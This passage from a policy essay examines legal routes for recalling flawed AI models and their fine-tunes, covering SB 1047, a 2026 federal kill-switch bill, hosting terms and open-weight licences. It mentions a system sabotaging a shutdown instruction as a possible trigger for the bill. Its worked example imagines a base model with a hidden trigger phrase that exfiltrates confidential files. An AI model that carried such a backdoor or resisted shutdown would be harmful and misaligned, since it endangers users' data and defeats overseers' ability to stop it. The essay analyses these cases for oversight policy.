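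The bill counted unmodified copies of a model as derivatives, but it counted fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded a customer's $50 fine-tune, even if it ran on the developer's own servers. This exclusion would hardly matter for an adapter, which stops working when the provider switches off its base model. But a provider that stored fine-tunes as full copies might have argued that it could leave them running. A court could have answered that each copy was itself a covered model, because its weights still depended on the original $100 million of training.

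The bill would have helped with the dilemma of sudden withdrawal in two ways. It would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would fully shut down a model, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital could then have known, at least in outline, what kind of flaw might cause it to lose its model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. California's next major law on advanced models, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no full-shutdown duty. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on similar measures and does not appear to require a recall either.

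### A federal proposal to shut models down

On 23 July 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a federal bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so in an emergency. Officials could start by restricting access or disabling a particular ability.

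The bill would cover companies that operate a system, offer it through an API or hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only published weights would not be covered. Possible triggers include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Many flaws that would justify recalling a fine-tune, such as a weakness that exposes a few thousand patient records, would probably not meet these tests.

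After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and notify affected users where possible. It might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Neither would fully replace a customer's fine-tune unless the provider had also trained the substitute on that customer's data.

### Suspending an account and ending a licence

A host does not need a government order to stop serving a customer's fine-tune. Besides safety exceptions like OpenAI's, hosts' business terms commonly let them suspend accounts that create a security risk. If the customer disagrees, the host can switch the model off before the dispute is resolved. The contract mainly affects whether the customer gets a refund or damages.

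Developers of open models have much weaker rights. Under the Llama 3.3 licence, Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches its terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". That would cover somebody who used the model for fraud. But a flaw in Llama is not a breach by its users, so Meta could not use this clause to recall the model from a law firm that had complied with the licence.

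If Meta ended someone's licence, a full fine-tune would presumably have to be deleted, because it contains a modified copy of Meta's weights. The owner of an adapter might be able to keep the adapter file but could no longer lawfully run the base model it needs.

Mistral 7B and gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence, under which the copyright permission is expressly irrevocable. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence comes closer to providing for a recall because it calls for users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", but this helps only if the developer publishes a corrected version.

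A developer could write a stronger clause that requires everyone to stop using a model within seven days of a safety notice. The EU's open-source exemption discourages this for less advanced models. According to the European Commission, a qualifying licence must guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. Proportionate limits on especially risky uses are acceptable, but a right to end all use would probably go too far. Models with systemic risk, for which a recall is most likely to matter, cannot get the exemption, so their developers would lose nothing under the Act by adding a recall clause.

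Enforcing the clause would still be difficult. The developer would have to find each holder, show that they still had a copy, and sue in a court with authority over them. A hub might remove uploads after a copyright complaint, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A court could order the hub to identify an uploader, but the hub may have no record of someone who got the model from a friend.

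Users who fear being responsible for a known flaw might cooperate voluntarily, but the developer should not count on licence terms to control users who want the flaw. William Fry similarly suggests, in discussing the EU's new image ban, that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

### One flawed base with 200 fine-tunes

Suppose an American company trains a base model for $150 million, publishes the weights under terms like Meta's, and also offers hosted fine-tuning. It then discovers that a hidden phrase makes the model send confidential files to a stranger. The model has 100 hosted fine-tunes and 100 made from the published weights, and all of them have inherited the trigger. Of the 100 made from the published weights, 50 are on a model hub under their makers' real names, 30 are there under pseudonyms, and 20 exist only on private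 computers. Nobody spent more than a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning.

The next table assumes that SB 1047 had become law and that the flaw was serious enough for each authority to act.

| Route | The 100 hosted fine-tunes | The 80 public fine-tunes on a hub | The 20 on private computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to the developer | The developer can stop them for EU customers | The developer can warn the makers but cannot make them stop | The developer probably cannot contact the owners |
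| SB 1047 | The developer must be able to stop them, with some doubt about cheap full copies | No duty to shut them down | No duty to shut them down |
| Existing contract or licence | The developer can suspend them | It can end the licence only of users who broke its terms | The same, if it can find them |
| Licence with a recall clause | The developer can suspend them | It can demand that the makers stop and ask the hub to remove the files | It can demand this only of owners it can identify |

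The developer can therefore stop 100 of the 200 without anyone else's help. With a recall clause and a cooperative hub, it might also get the 80 public uploads removed. That would end new downloads from those pages, but the developer would still have to find each user who had already downloaded a copy.

The developer might do better to find out where the public fine-tunes run. If 40 of their owners rent machines from three hosting companies, those companies could suspend all 40 under their own terms, even though the developer controls none of them. The Commission could not use Article 93 to order this, because a host does not become the model's provider by running someone else's fine-tune. The developer would have to persuade the companies, and each would decide whether the danger justified cutting off its customers.
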